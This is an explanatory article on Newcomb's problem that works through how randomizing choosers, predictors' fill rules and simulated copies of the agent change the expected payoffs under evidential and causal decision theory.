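# Randomizing Agents and Predictors in Newcomb-like Problems

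## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does it mean to randomize in it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A predictor forecasts which of two options you will take and sets out money according to the forecast. You then choose, knowing everything about the arrangement except the forecast. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice. They mostly assume that you will pick one option or the other yourself, but you could also let a coin flip decide. The predictor might then know that you will flip a fair coin but not how it will land, so it is unclear what the predictor should forecast or whether the puzzle still arises. The same difficulty applies to language models, which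 usually draw their answers from a probability distribution.

### The boxes and the payoffs

In Newcomb's problem, you face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined you and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would one-box, but left the box empty if it predicted that you would two-box.

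| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The order of events is essential. The predictor makes its forecast, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and doesn't touch the boxes again. You choose after that. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives you ample time to think, with pencil and paper, after the predictor has finished, so this thinking cannot affect what the box contains. Neal's predictor is part of the physical world. It works from an examination and perhaps from your history, and it cannot look into the future.

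### The case for one box

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. To apply it, let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose that R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The expected payoffs are then:

- One-boxing: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R
- Two-boxing: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

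If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), which simplifies to R > 0.5005. When R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing has one of $101,000.

The threshold is so close to one half because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives the general condition for a small prize x and a large prize z. EDT recommends taking one box when the probability of a two-boxing forecast given two-boxing exceeds its probability given one-boxing by more than x/z. Here x/z is 0.001 and the difference is R − (1 − R), or 2R − 1, so R must again exceed 0.5005. Neal points out that even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, any accuracy above 0.55 would be enough. The EDT argument therefore works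 without a near-perfect predictor, although Nozick thought that the problem was intuitively compelling only with one. He presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this and thinks that many people would still take only one.

EDT evaluates an act using everything the agent knows, but R is only a statistic about people in general. You can therefore use R in the calculation only if nothing you know about yourself makes the predictor more or less likely to be right about you, given the act you perform. Neal makes this an explicit condition of the problem, and it becomes important once coins are involved.

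### The case for two boxes

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Your act doesn't affect whether the opaque box is full, so CDT uses the same probability q that it is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect CDT's recommendation. You can also see this without probabilities, because the lower row of the table is better by $1,000 in each column. Decision theorists call this *dominance* and say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

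Dominance reasoning can mislead when an act influences the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. A one-boxer might hope to find the same mistake in the argument for taking two boxes, since the box's contents correlate so well with the act.

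Nozick considered this reply and rejected it, most accessibly in a letter printed in Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In his example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The career correlates with the gene but cannot change it, so Nozick concludes that correlation alone is no reason to give up dominance.

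One-boxers usually answer that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Causal decision theorists agree, but don't think this settles the matter. In their view the set-up rewards irrational people, and someone who one-boxes and finds a million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner's column, argued that one-boxers compare the average takings of two groups of people, when the question is about the options open to one person. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing without relying on the causal dominance principle, to which they offer counterexamples.

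Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two; most of the others thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. We can ask how a coin flip changes the problem without settling that dispute, but we need to consider both calculations because the coin flip affects them differently.

### Mixes and samples

A *mix*, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, is a probability distribution over actions. The agent's action is drawn at random from the mix, and the action drawn is called the *sample*. Newcomb's problem has two actions, so a mix can be described by a single number p, the probability of one-boxing. An agent with p = 0.7 still takes either one box or both. Ordinary one-boxing is the mix p = 1, and ordinary two-boxing is the mix p = 0.

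The distinction between the distribution p and the action sampled from it matters because a predictor may have access to one and not the other. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a formal model in which the agent first selects p, the parts of the world that depend on the agent then respond to p, and separate random draws finally produce particular actions. A predictor in this model responds to p, so it may be entirely right about p and still wrong about which action is drawn.

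For CDT, a mix in the standard problem is just a way of sometimes giving up $1,000. Holding the contents of the box fixed, a mix of p is worth

p × 1,000,000q + (1 − p) × (1,000,000q + 1,000) = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0. The corresponding calculation for EDT cannot start yet. It needs the probability that the box is full given that you have adopted the mix p, and the usual statement of the problem supplies only the probability that the predictor is right about your act. This is partly because hardly anyone has needed the other number. Neal observes that the usual arguments lead people to prefer one box or to prefer two, and neither preference gives them a reason to randomize.

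### Where the randomness comes from

"Flipping a coin" can refer to at least three kinds of process, which differ in whether a predictor can foresee the sample they produce.

Nothing in the earlier state of the world determines the outcome of a physically indeterministic event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom on the standard reading of quantum mechanics. A predictor with complete knowledge of you, your device and the room would know only the probability of each result. An ordinary coin flip is less certain to be unpredictable, because a coin is a mechanical object. Neal allows for a fanciful predictor that simulates the chooser's surroundings in enough detail to predict coin flips too.

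A pseudorandom generator is a computer program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The seed determines the whole sequence. If you use such a generator to choose your act and don't know its seed, you can reasonably treat the act as having probability p. A predictor who has the program and the seed, and knows which number in the sequence you will use, can run the program first and learn what you will do.

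People can also try to randomize in their heads. Neal's example is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Few people know offhand whether theirs do, so the result is effectively random to the person deciding. But your phone number was fixed before the prediction, so a predictor that foresees you will use this method could do the same sum. In a story by Leslie (1991), a chooser has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and "as randomly as I could", and each time he has found his choice correctly named in a message in the opaque box. A predictor would correctly guess even twenty fair, unforeseeable coin flips in a row only about once in a million attempts. So if the story is true, the predictor could foresee the choices he tried to make at random.

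The relevant kind of randomness therefore depends on the observer. The same act can have probability one half for the agent and probability one for the predictor.

### Why an unforeseeable coin causes trouble

Suppose now that the randomizing works, so that nothing the predictor can learn beforehand bears on the sample once it knows p. Say that it forecasts one-boxing with probability s. Forecast and sample are then independent, and the forecast is right with probability

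ps + (1 − p)(1 − s).

For a fair coin (p = 1/2), this probability is one half whatever s is. For any other p, the predictor does best by always forecasting the more likely act, which makes it right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. It can therefore be right about you 99 times in 100 only if your p is at least 0.99 or at most 0.01.

The predictor cannot be highly accurate about whatever anyone does if people are free to decide by tossing coins whose outcomes it can't foresee. Nozick's solution was to stipulate that the opaque box is empty if the predictor expects the agent to randomize. This discourages randomizing but doesn't make the coin any more predictable.

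A good track record does not remove the conflict. If one chooser in five flips a fair coin and the predictor is always right about the other four, its overall accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but its accuracy for those who flip a coin is only 0.5.

The overall accuracy is even more misleading in an example from Neal. Everybody randomizes: half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly and predicts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second. It is right about 80 percent of those who one-box and 80 percent of those who two-box. An outsider who put R = 0.8 into the EDT formulas would value one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

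Suppose a participant has settled on p = 0.8 and knows how the predictor works. She can infer that it forecast one-boxing and that the million is in the box. The forecast is then certainly right if her draw selects one box and certainly wrong if it selects two. Her overall probability that the forecast is right is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, but her act no longer gives her any evidence about the money. In philosophers' terms, her knowledge of p *screens off* the draw from the contents of the box. One-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so EDT, like CDT, now recommends taking both boxes. Neal's remedy for such cases is to weaken the accuracy condition, requiring only that the forecast have probability R of being right before the draw, not that it have the same probability given each act.

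### What makes a problem Newcomb-like

Definitions of "Newcomb-like" vary. Cooper and colleagues apply the term to any problem in which CDT and EDT recommend different acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature is an inferior act that correlates with a good state without causally promoting it. This definition includes medical cases with no predictor, such as one in which an attractive habit shares a cause with a disease. When there is a predictor, a problem is Newcomb-like if the prediction is already fixed when the agent acts, the act does not causally influence it, and EDT and CDT recommend different acts.

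An agent may influence a prediction even though it is made before she acts. What she does this afternoon cannot affect a prediction made this morning, but what she was already disposed to do at breakfast perhaps could. Sjölander's causal diagram has no arrow from the act to the prediction, but it has one to the prediction from the decision theory the agent follows, since that theory might show in her eye movements or neural activity while the predictor examines her. A mix can occupy the same position in the diagram as the decision theory. If she settled on p before the examination, that choice may have helped cause the prediction, whereas the later draw cannot have done so.

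EDT and CDT disagree only if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and they can agree even when the predictor is excellent. Neal discusses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle, right 99 percent of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that her opaque box is empty before she decides. Both theories then recommend taking both boxes.

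An agent who knows her own mix may be in much the same position as this contestant. Once she has settled on p, she learns nothing more about the box from a draw that nobody could foresee, so two-boxing is rational under both theories. The theories can still differ on which p she should choose, because the predictor may well have foreseen that choice.

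## What does the predictor do with an agent that flips a coin?

In the first endnote of his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulates that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects you to randomize your choice "consciously". You might flip a coin, for example, or resolve to do one thing if the next object you happen to see is blue and the other if it isn't. His stipulation is a *fill rule*, a rule that determines whether the opaque box is full or empty based on what the predictor knows about the agent. Other writers have since used different fill rules. On average, deciding by a fair coin earns you almost $1 million less than one-boxing under some rules and $500 more under others.

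### Nozick's rule and its wording

Suppose you take one box with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and the predictor foresees that you will randomize. Under Nozick's rule, the opaque box is then empty. You get nothing if your draw selects one box and $1,000 if it selects two, so your expected payoff is 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This is always less than the $1,000 you would get by taking both boxes for certain. Even a small chance of taking both boxes sharply lowers the payoff from that of ordinary one-boxing. Someone with p = 0.999 takes one box 999 times in 1,000, but her expected payoff is $1.

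The rule preserves the problem by deterring people from randomizing, since the predictor can be as accurate as you like about people who don't. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, gives this as the rule's purpose and applies it to every choice that comes from a mixed strategy. When people randomize anyway, the rule can make the predictor seem less accurate. If an empty box counts as a forecast of two-boxing, the forecast for someone who one-boxes with probability 0.9 is wrong nine times in ten, even though a forecast of one-boxing would be right nine times in ten. You could avoid this by treating "she will randomize" as a separate forecast, which is correct whenever she flips the coin.

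In his 1974 letter to Gardner's *Scientific American* column, Nozick again says, in parentheses, that the box stays empty if the predictor expects you to base your choice on "some random event". He drops the word "consciously" from his earlier wording without explanation, and may only have been abbreviating. He doesn't discuss coins further, and none of the letters he describes relies on one, although several readers wanted to outwit the predictor. Some planned to settle on one box while the predictor could still examine them, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarks that they underestimated the predictor, presumably because a good predictor would foresee the change of mind too. That reply doesn't work against a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, so the problem needs a separate clause for coins.

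The two wordings cover different people. Someone who deliberates in the ordinary way, but whose final judgement depends on a chance event in her brain, bases her choice on a random event without consciously randomizing. Neal's chooser, who relies on the sum of his phone number's digits, means to randomize, but that sum is not a random event. Math Lair's *Newcomb's Paradox*, an introductory web page, has another version, in which the box stays empty if you avoid making a choice, for example by flipping a coin. But it is odd to say that someone who carefully settles on p = 0.9 is avoiding a choice.

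Without the word "consciously" in Nozick's original wording, nearly everyone might count as randomizing. In the comments on *Cheating Omega*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader proposed that the predictor fill the box only for people who one-box with probability 1. Others answered that nobody would then get the million, because you might die before deciding, or something outside you might alter your choice. The reader lowered the requirement to 99.95 percent. Nozick's wording avoids the problem because such accidents are not conscious randomizing. But it also doesn't exclude a person who can't make up her mind and finally picks on impulse, though she may be as hard to predict as a coin.

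People who try to randomize without a device may also fail. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a program he wrote for a class at Berkeley that guessed whether a person would next type "f" or "d". It was right about 70 percent of the time, because most people alternate too often. Only one student held it to 50 percent, and he told Aaronson that he "just used his free will". The program could learn from a long run of key presses, whereas Newcomb's predictor has only one choice to predict, so the result doesn't apply directly to Newcomb's problem. It does show that p has to be assessed relative to what the predictor knows.

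The same point answers a question that a reader raised in the comments on *Cheating Omega*. The reader asked how an agent could choose between one-boxing with probability 0.8 and with probability 0.9, since there is also some probability that she will settle on each. If the two are equally likely and the predictor can't tell which she will adopt, then her p, given what the predictor knows, is 0.85.

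### Is the rule arbitrary?

Neal objects that the rule is an unmotivated restriction on how people may choose. He compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. He thinks everyone would find that rule odd, and that forbidding a strategy people commonly use in games is similarly odd.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because using an unforeseeable coin makes a person less predictable and reasoning with logarithms doesn't. There is a reason for the rule, since Neal's own example of the two groups of randomizers shows that such mixes break his accuracy condition.

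His objection is stronger if we take it to be about the penalty. Nozick's rule pays people for how they decide as well as for what they are likely to do. If you take one box because of a coin flip, you do what the millionaires did but leave with nothing. *Cheating Omega*, in a reply to a critic, suggests two gentler ways to keep coins out of the problem. The chooser might promise not to use a randomizing device, or the predictor might make its offer only to people it can predict. Either would leave the original choice between two acts unchanged. If we want to let randomizers play without punishing them, we need to know what the predictor can find out about them.

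### Three things the predictor might learn

*How to formalize predictors*, another LessWrong post, asks what information the predictor gets if a man called Bob decides by flipping a coin. It lists three possibilities:

- **The odds.** The predictor learns that Bob will one-box with probability one half.
- **An independent draw.** The predictor learns "Bob will one-box" or "Bob will two-box", drawn at random with the same odds as Bob's decision but separately from it.
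- **The actual sample.** The predictor learns what Bob will in fact do.

The independent draw is probably the least familiar of these. For example, the predictor might run a perfect model of Bob that flips its own coin. The model's coin has the same odds as Bob's, but the predictor can't learn anything from how it lands about how Bob's will land.

The post's author prefers the independent draw, mainly because it lets us remove the predictor from the problem. In game theory, an *information set* is a group of points in a game that a player cannot tell apart, so he must follow the same strategy at all of them. We can treat the predictor's draw as an extra visit by Bob to the information set he occupies when he stands before the boxes. His decision on one visit determines whether the opaque box is filled, and his decision on the other determines which boxes he takes. He can't tell which visit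 he is on, so he uses the same p for both, but he flips a new coin each time. This leaves a one-player game, as if Bob had decided once, forgotten it and decided again.

The author reports that this method recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and paying in Counterfactual Mugging. In the latter puzzle, a predictor asks you for money after a coin lands against you. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have rewarded you only if it expected you to pay in the present case. The method also makes precise a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor draws from the decision Bob would make if he saw both boxes full.

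The author has two objections to a predictor that learns the odds. The game tree becomes enormous, because it needs a branch for everything the predictor might learn and p can take any value from 0 to 1. Some fill rules also leave Bob without a best strategy. The author considers learning the actual sample too demanding, since the predictor must foresee every source of randomness Bob might use as well as how he makes decisions.

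One commenter doubted that these complaints are relevant to how an agent should choose. We can describe a fill rule as a function of p without drawing a tree, and a decision theory can rank the available mixes correctly even if no mix is best. The commenter was more sympathetic to the complaint about the actual sample, if the point is that agents can easily make themselves unpredictable in practice. The author conceded that the preference comes partly from liking game theory, where independent draws always lead to games with solutions.

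The author also gave an argument that seems better. A predictor can estimate the odds by taking many independent draws, without ever knowing them exactly. If Bob uses a fair coin, for example, the share of one-boxing results in 100 draws will typically be within about five percentage points of one half.

Another commenter thought that the answer depends on how powerful the predictor is. A mind reader knows only what Bob knows, which before the flip is just the odds. A "Laplace demon", which can follow the movement of Bob's hand and the currents in the air, knows how an ordinary coin will land but not a quantum one. A "demiurge" that has already watched the whole history of the universe knows how either coin will land. A third reader suggested specifying the kind of predictor or considering all of them. This seems right, because each kind of knowledge leads to a different problem. If the coin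 is truly unforeseeable, the predictor can use only the odds or independent draws.

### Payoffs when the chance of a full box equals p

Whatever the fill rule, your payoff has two parts: $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 if you take both boxes. Let F(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the box for someone with mix p. The expected payoff is then

1,000,000F(p) + 1,000(1 − p).

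This formula holds whether or not the contents of the box correlate with your draw, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated. The correlation does affect the predictor's accuracy, which here means the probability that the box matches the sampled act (full when you take one box, empty when you take both).

The best p maximizes the formula, and EDT recommends it when the options are mixes. CDT holds the contents fixed, so it recommends p = 0 under every fill rule.

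If the predictor knows the actual sample, its accuracy is 1 for every value of p. It fills the box exactly when you will take one box, so F(p) = p. The expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. A fair coin earns $500,500 on average, halfway between a thousand and a million.

If the predictor makes an independent draw instead, there are four possible results:

| Predictor's draw | Your act | Probability | Payoff |
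|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | p² | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | p(1 − p) | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | p(1 − p) | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

Adding these up gives

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The expected payoff is the same as before, because you sometimes get $1,001,000 but equally often get nothing, and these results cancel out on average. But the predictor's accuracy is now only p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for a fair coin, 0.82 for p = 0.9, and 1 only for agents that don't randomize.

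Aaronson gets this formula in a slightly different way. When a student in his lecture asks why you can't get out of the paradox by flipping a coin, he describes a predictor that calculates p and then fills the box with probability p. The result is mathematically the same as an independent draw. Since p = 1 is still best, he concludes that randomness "really doesn't change the fundamental nature of the paradox".

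Aaronson had given the same formula in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. When a reader objected that no predictor can be 100 percent accurate about a coin, he agreed but said that the predictor only has to calculate your probabilities. He thought that this would be enough even if quantum events in your brain affect your choice, though he added that quantum mechanics might prevent the predictor from learning the state of your brain.

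Neal observes that the proportional rule preserves the point of Newcomb's problem, since EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, and that the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half. Aaronson's argument therefore works only for the fill rule he chose. It shows that a predictor can make coin flipping unprofitable without knowing how the coin will land, but not that every reasonable predictor would do so. A predictor that maximizes its accuracy would not use his rule.

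A commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggested a related scheme, in which the predictor removes money from the opaque box in proportion to the probability of two-boxing. The box then holds $1,000,000p for certain, and the expected payoff is again 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). The original poster replied that this is a different game, because the predictor must either fill the box or leave it empty.

### Cheating Omega

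LessWrong writers often call Newcomb's predictor "Omega". In *Cheating Omega*, the chooser decides to flip two quantum coins and take both boxes only if both land tails, so p is 3/4. Omega can't foresee the flips, so its most accurate forecast is that she will take one box, and it fills the opaque box. Three of the four equally likely results pay $1,000,000 and the fourth pays $1,001,000. The average is $1,000,250, $250 more than ordinary one-boxing pays.

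Omega fills the box whenever p is greater than one half, and the expected payoff is then $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − p). This payoff increases as p falls, approaching $1,000,500 as p nears one half.

The author supports Omega's forecast by comparing it to guessing draws from an urn that holds three purple sweets for every yellow one. If you have to predict four draws, your best guess is purple every time, not three purples and a yellow. This is correct, because at p = 3/4 Omega is right 75 percent of the time if it always forecasts the likelier act, but only 62.5 percent of the time if it picks its forecast at random with the same odds. Neal also mentions a more generous way of scoring, which counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least one half, even if the chooser then takes both boxes.

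But Omega, the best guesser, gives choosers an incentive to become hard to guess. They do better by moving p down towards one half, where Omega is right only half the time. Against Aaronson's predictor, they do better by moving p up to 1, where the predictor is always right. So if choosers respond to the payoffs, Aaronson's predictor ends up with the better record, even though it guesses worse against any given mix.

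The author of *Cheating Omega* sees part of this difficulty. Once choosers start using quantum dice, Omega's record will suffer, and later choosers won't know whether to blame Omega or the people who came before them. The author asks whether Omega should punish randomizers by leaning towards forecasts of two-boxing, even at some cost to its accuracy. We can calculate how far it would have to lean. Ordinary one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if Omega recognizes it, so a mix is no better than one-boxing when

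1,000,000F(p) + 1,000(1 − p) ≤ 1,000,000,

that is, when the probability of an empty box is at least (1 − p)/1,000. For a fair coin this is only one chance in 2,000, and for p = 3/4 it is one in 4,000. Omega could therefore remove the incentive to randomize and lose almost no accuracy. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty every time, which is 2,000 times as often as it needs to for a fair coin. This supports Neal's complaint, at least as a complaint about the size of the penalty. It also means that Nozick's rule would still deter people if the predictor failed to notice the great majority of coin flippers.

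*Cheating Omega* also considers less reliable predictors, by having Omega reverse some of its forecasts at random:

| Share of forecasts Omega leaves unreversed | One-boxing | Two flips (p = 3/4) | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $990,250 | $11,000 |
| 50.1% | $501,000 | $501,250 | $500,000 |

The two flips earn $250 more than one-boxing in both cases. The author then compares this with an Omega that guesses by flipping a coin, and says two-boxing would then earn $500 more than one-boxing. Quantum dice can also earn up to $500 more than one-boxing, however good Omega is, so the author concludes that Newcomb's problem stops being Newcomb-like once you have such dice.

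The arithmetic here contains a slip. Against a guessing Omega, two-boxing is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing, so using dice against a good predictor is not equivalent to two-boxing against an ignorant one. The conclusion also seems wrong because you still need Omega to believe that p, your probability of one-boxing, is above one half, while CDT still recommends lowering p to zero because it treats the contents as fixed. The theories still recommend different mixes, even if the draw itself is no longer evidence about the box once you know p.

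### Has the chooser changed the problem?

Several commenters said that the strategy in *Cheating Omega* works only because it changes the problem. One wrote that if Omega mispredicts this chooser a quarter of the time, it is less accurate than the problem stipulates. Another insisted that nothing you do after Omega has set down the boxes can lead it to reward a two-boxer. The author replies that quantum random number generators exist and omniscient predictors don't, so a decision theory for the real world has to handle such generators. The author accepts that a pseudorandom generator wouldn't be enough.

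Both sides can be right, depending on how we read the problem. If Omega is never wrong about what anyone does, it must know how the two flips will land, and they earn $750,250 instead of $1,000,250. If we are told only that Omega has been right every time so far, perhaps nobody has used a quantum coin before, in which case Omega's record is weak evidence about someone who does.

The story at the end of the post shows how a perfect record could mislead. Omega reveals that it has been guessing with a quantum coin and destroying the universe whenever it guesses wrong. The story assumes the many-worlds interpretation, on which every result happens in some branch of reality. The chooser ignores the branches in which she no longer exists, which leaves three results of $1,000,000 and one of $1,000. The average is $750,250, and she decides to take one box. A predictor that knows the sample would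 give the same average. Removing every wrong guess leaves only the cases in which the box matches the act, so her calculation treats a coin-flipping Omega as if it could see the future.

One reader suggested that Omega could restore its accuracy by putting the opaque box in a quantum superposition linked to the chooser's coins. The box would then hold the million if at least one coin landed heads and blank paper if neither did. The post's author objected that this makes the arrangement an ordinary exchange, because the contents would depend on something that happens after Omega has finished.

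Nozick considered a similar idea in 1974, after the physicist Mohan Kalelkar wrote to suggest that the box might be neither definitely full nor definitely empty until somebody opens it. Nozick replied by imagining a box that is transparent on the far side, with a person who has been staring into it for a week. He didn't think the observer would make a significant difference to the choice. But the observer would see whether the money was there before the coins were flipped, so the linked superposition couldn't survive until the flip.

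### Filling the box above a threshold

Omega's rule is one of a family of rules under which the predictor fills the box whenever p is above some threshold t. An agent above the threshold has an expected payoff of 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p), so her gain over certain one-boxing approaches a maximum of 1,000(1 − t) as p falls toward t. That maximum is $500 with a threshold of one half, and 50 cents with the threshold of 99.95 percent from the comments on *Cheating Omega*. A high threshold thus works much like Nozick's rule, except that a small chance of two-boxing by accident doesn't leave the box empty. It shares the drawback that a person with p = 0.9 finds the box empty, although she will probably take only that box.

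At the other extreme, t = 0 means that the predictor fills the box unless you are certain to take both. *How to formalize predictors* gives this rule as an example of a problem without a best strategy. Your expected payoff is $1,000,990 with p = 0.01 and $1,000,999 with p = 0.001. You can always get closer to $1,001,000 by making p smaller, but at p = 0 the payoff drops to $1,000.

A less extreme rule can also leave the agent with no best p. If the predictor fills the box only when p is above one half, the agent can always earn more by choosing a p slightly closer to one half. If the predictor also fills the box at exactly one half, a fair coin is best and earns $1,000,500 on average. In practice, a randomizing device has a limited number of settings, so one of them will be best. Someone with two fair coins can make p equal to 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. If the predictor fills the box unless two-boxing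 is certain, she should choose 1/4, which earns $1,000,750 on average. The lack of a best p is therefore a weak reason to rule out predictors that know the odds.

A predictor trying to be accurate wouldn't use this particular rule, which is a better reason to doubt it. The rule's accuracy for anyone who mixes is p, so it is nearly always wrong about the people who earn the most from it.

The table below compares the main rules. If a predictor takes a majority vote among several independent draws, its probability of filling the box lies between the probabilities given by the proportional rule and the rule of filling the box when p exceeds one half.

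| Fill rule | Expected payoff | Best p | Accuracy about the sampled act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's rule: empty for any real mix | 1,000(1 − p) if p < 1; 1,000,000 if p = 1 | 1 | 1 − p for a real mix; 1 if p is 0 or 1 |
| Full if the actual sample is one-boxing | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | 1 | 1 |
| Full if an independent draw is one-boxing, or full with probability p (Aaronson) | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | 1 | p² + (1 − p)² |
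| Full if p is above one half | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) above one half; 1,000(1 − p) otherwise | None; payoff approaches 1,000,500 as p falls towards one half | The larger of p and 1 − p |
| Full unless two-boxing is certain | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) if p > 0; 1,000 if p = 0 | None; payoff approaches 1,001,000 as p falls towards 0 | p if p > 0; 1 if p = 0 |

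## What is the best mix against a predictor that runs copies of the agent?

A predictor could forecast your choice by running a detailed simulation of you facing the same decision. If you randomize, the simulated copy's choice is only an independent draw from your mix. But the copy may have thoughts just like yours, and if you can't tell whether you are the copy, CDT may recommend taking one box. If the predictor runs several copies and predicts the choice most of them make, CDT and EDT can both recommend a mix.

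### One copy

Aaronson gave an early version of this argument in his lecture. You could base your choice on anything, such as the number of letters in your first-grade teacher's name. A predictor that never fails would therefore have to know everything about you that might matter, and Aaronson concludes that it would in effect have to create a copy of you. While you deliberate, you can't know whether you are the original or the copy. He repeats the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he describes it as the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. The argument doesn't require backward causation, since the copy chooses before the predictor fills the box.

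Aaronson agreed when a student objected that a predictor could do well most of the time with limited data. The argument therefore applies only to predictors that run something like you. Neal thinks an accuracy of about 0.9999 would require such a simulation, which is far beyond present technology. He recommends taking both boxes when a predictor relies instead on broad categories of people.

Neal also turns the argument into a calculation. Suppose that the predictor runs one copy and you think you are equally likely to be the copy or the real chooser. If you are real, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you are the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real chooser's box. For CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

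½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better only if you are the real agent and not the predictor's copy. One-boxing has the same expected advantage whatever the other instance of you does, so no mix can improve on always one-boxing (p = 1).

EDT also recommends taking only one box, by a margin of 999,000R dollars, where R is the predictor's accuracy. This is nearly twice CDT's margin when R is close to 1. Neal explains that CDT counts only what one instance of you causes, while EDT also counts the likelihood that the other instance will do the same.

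The CDT argument for one-boxing holds even if your chance of being the copy is far below one half. If c is that chance, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000c exceeds 1,000(1 − c), that is, when c is above 1/1,001.

### If you can tell, or don't care

The calculation assumes that you can't tell whether you are the copy. Neal bases this on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of, so that an accurate simulation of you would be conscious. If you think a simulation would have no experiences, you can infer from your own experiences that you are real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. But an accurate copy would wrongly conclude that it is real and take both boxes too, so you would probably find the opaque box empty.

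The other assumption is that you would want the real chooser to win the money even if you were the copy. The copy won't receive anything, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. If you wouldn't care about the real chooser as a copy, your choice matters to you only if you are real. CDT then recommends two boxes and EDT recommends one, for the usual reasons.

Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the copy's thoughts are almost identical to the real chooser's and the copy never knows that it is a copy. He also argues that someone so narrowly selfish would have no reason to care about her own future self. This argument seems weaker, because she could reply that she will become her future self but will never become the original. Slight concern for the real chooser is enough, though. With even odds of being the copy, CDT favours one box if she would value a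 dollar for the real chooser at more than a tenth of a cent.

### Three copies and a majority vote

Since a predictor probably couldn't measure or simulate a brain perfectly, it might run several copies and forecast whatever most of them do. Running several would be pointless if the copies were deterministic and identical. Neal considers three copies whose choices differ only because they randomize. Each copy, like the real chooser, independently takes one box with probability p.

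Two particular copies take one box while the third takes both with probability p²(1 − p). There are three ways to choose the two, and all three copies take one box with probability p³. The probability that a majority takes one box, and hence that the opaque box is full, is therefore

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The real chooser's expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p).

A mix can be better than certain one-boxing. Suppose each instance takes both boxes with a small probability e, so that p = 1 − e. The real chooser gains an average of 1,000e dollars from the transparent box. She loses the million only if at least two copies take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e². When e is small enough, the gain outweighs the expected loss.

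The best p is where the payoff stops rising and starts to fall. The derivative of q is 6p(1 − p), so at this point

6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0, or p(1 − p) = 1/6,000.

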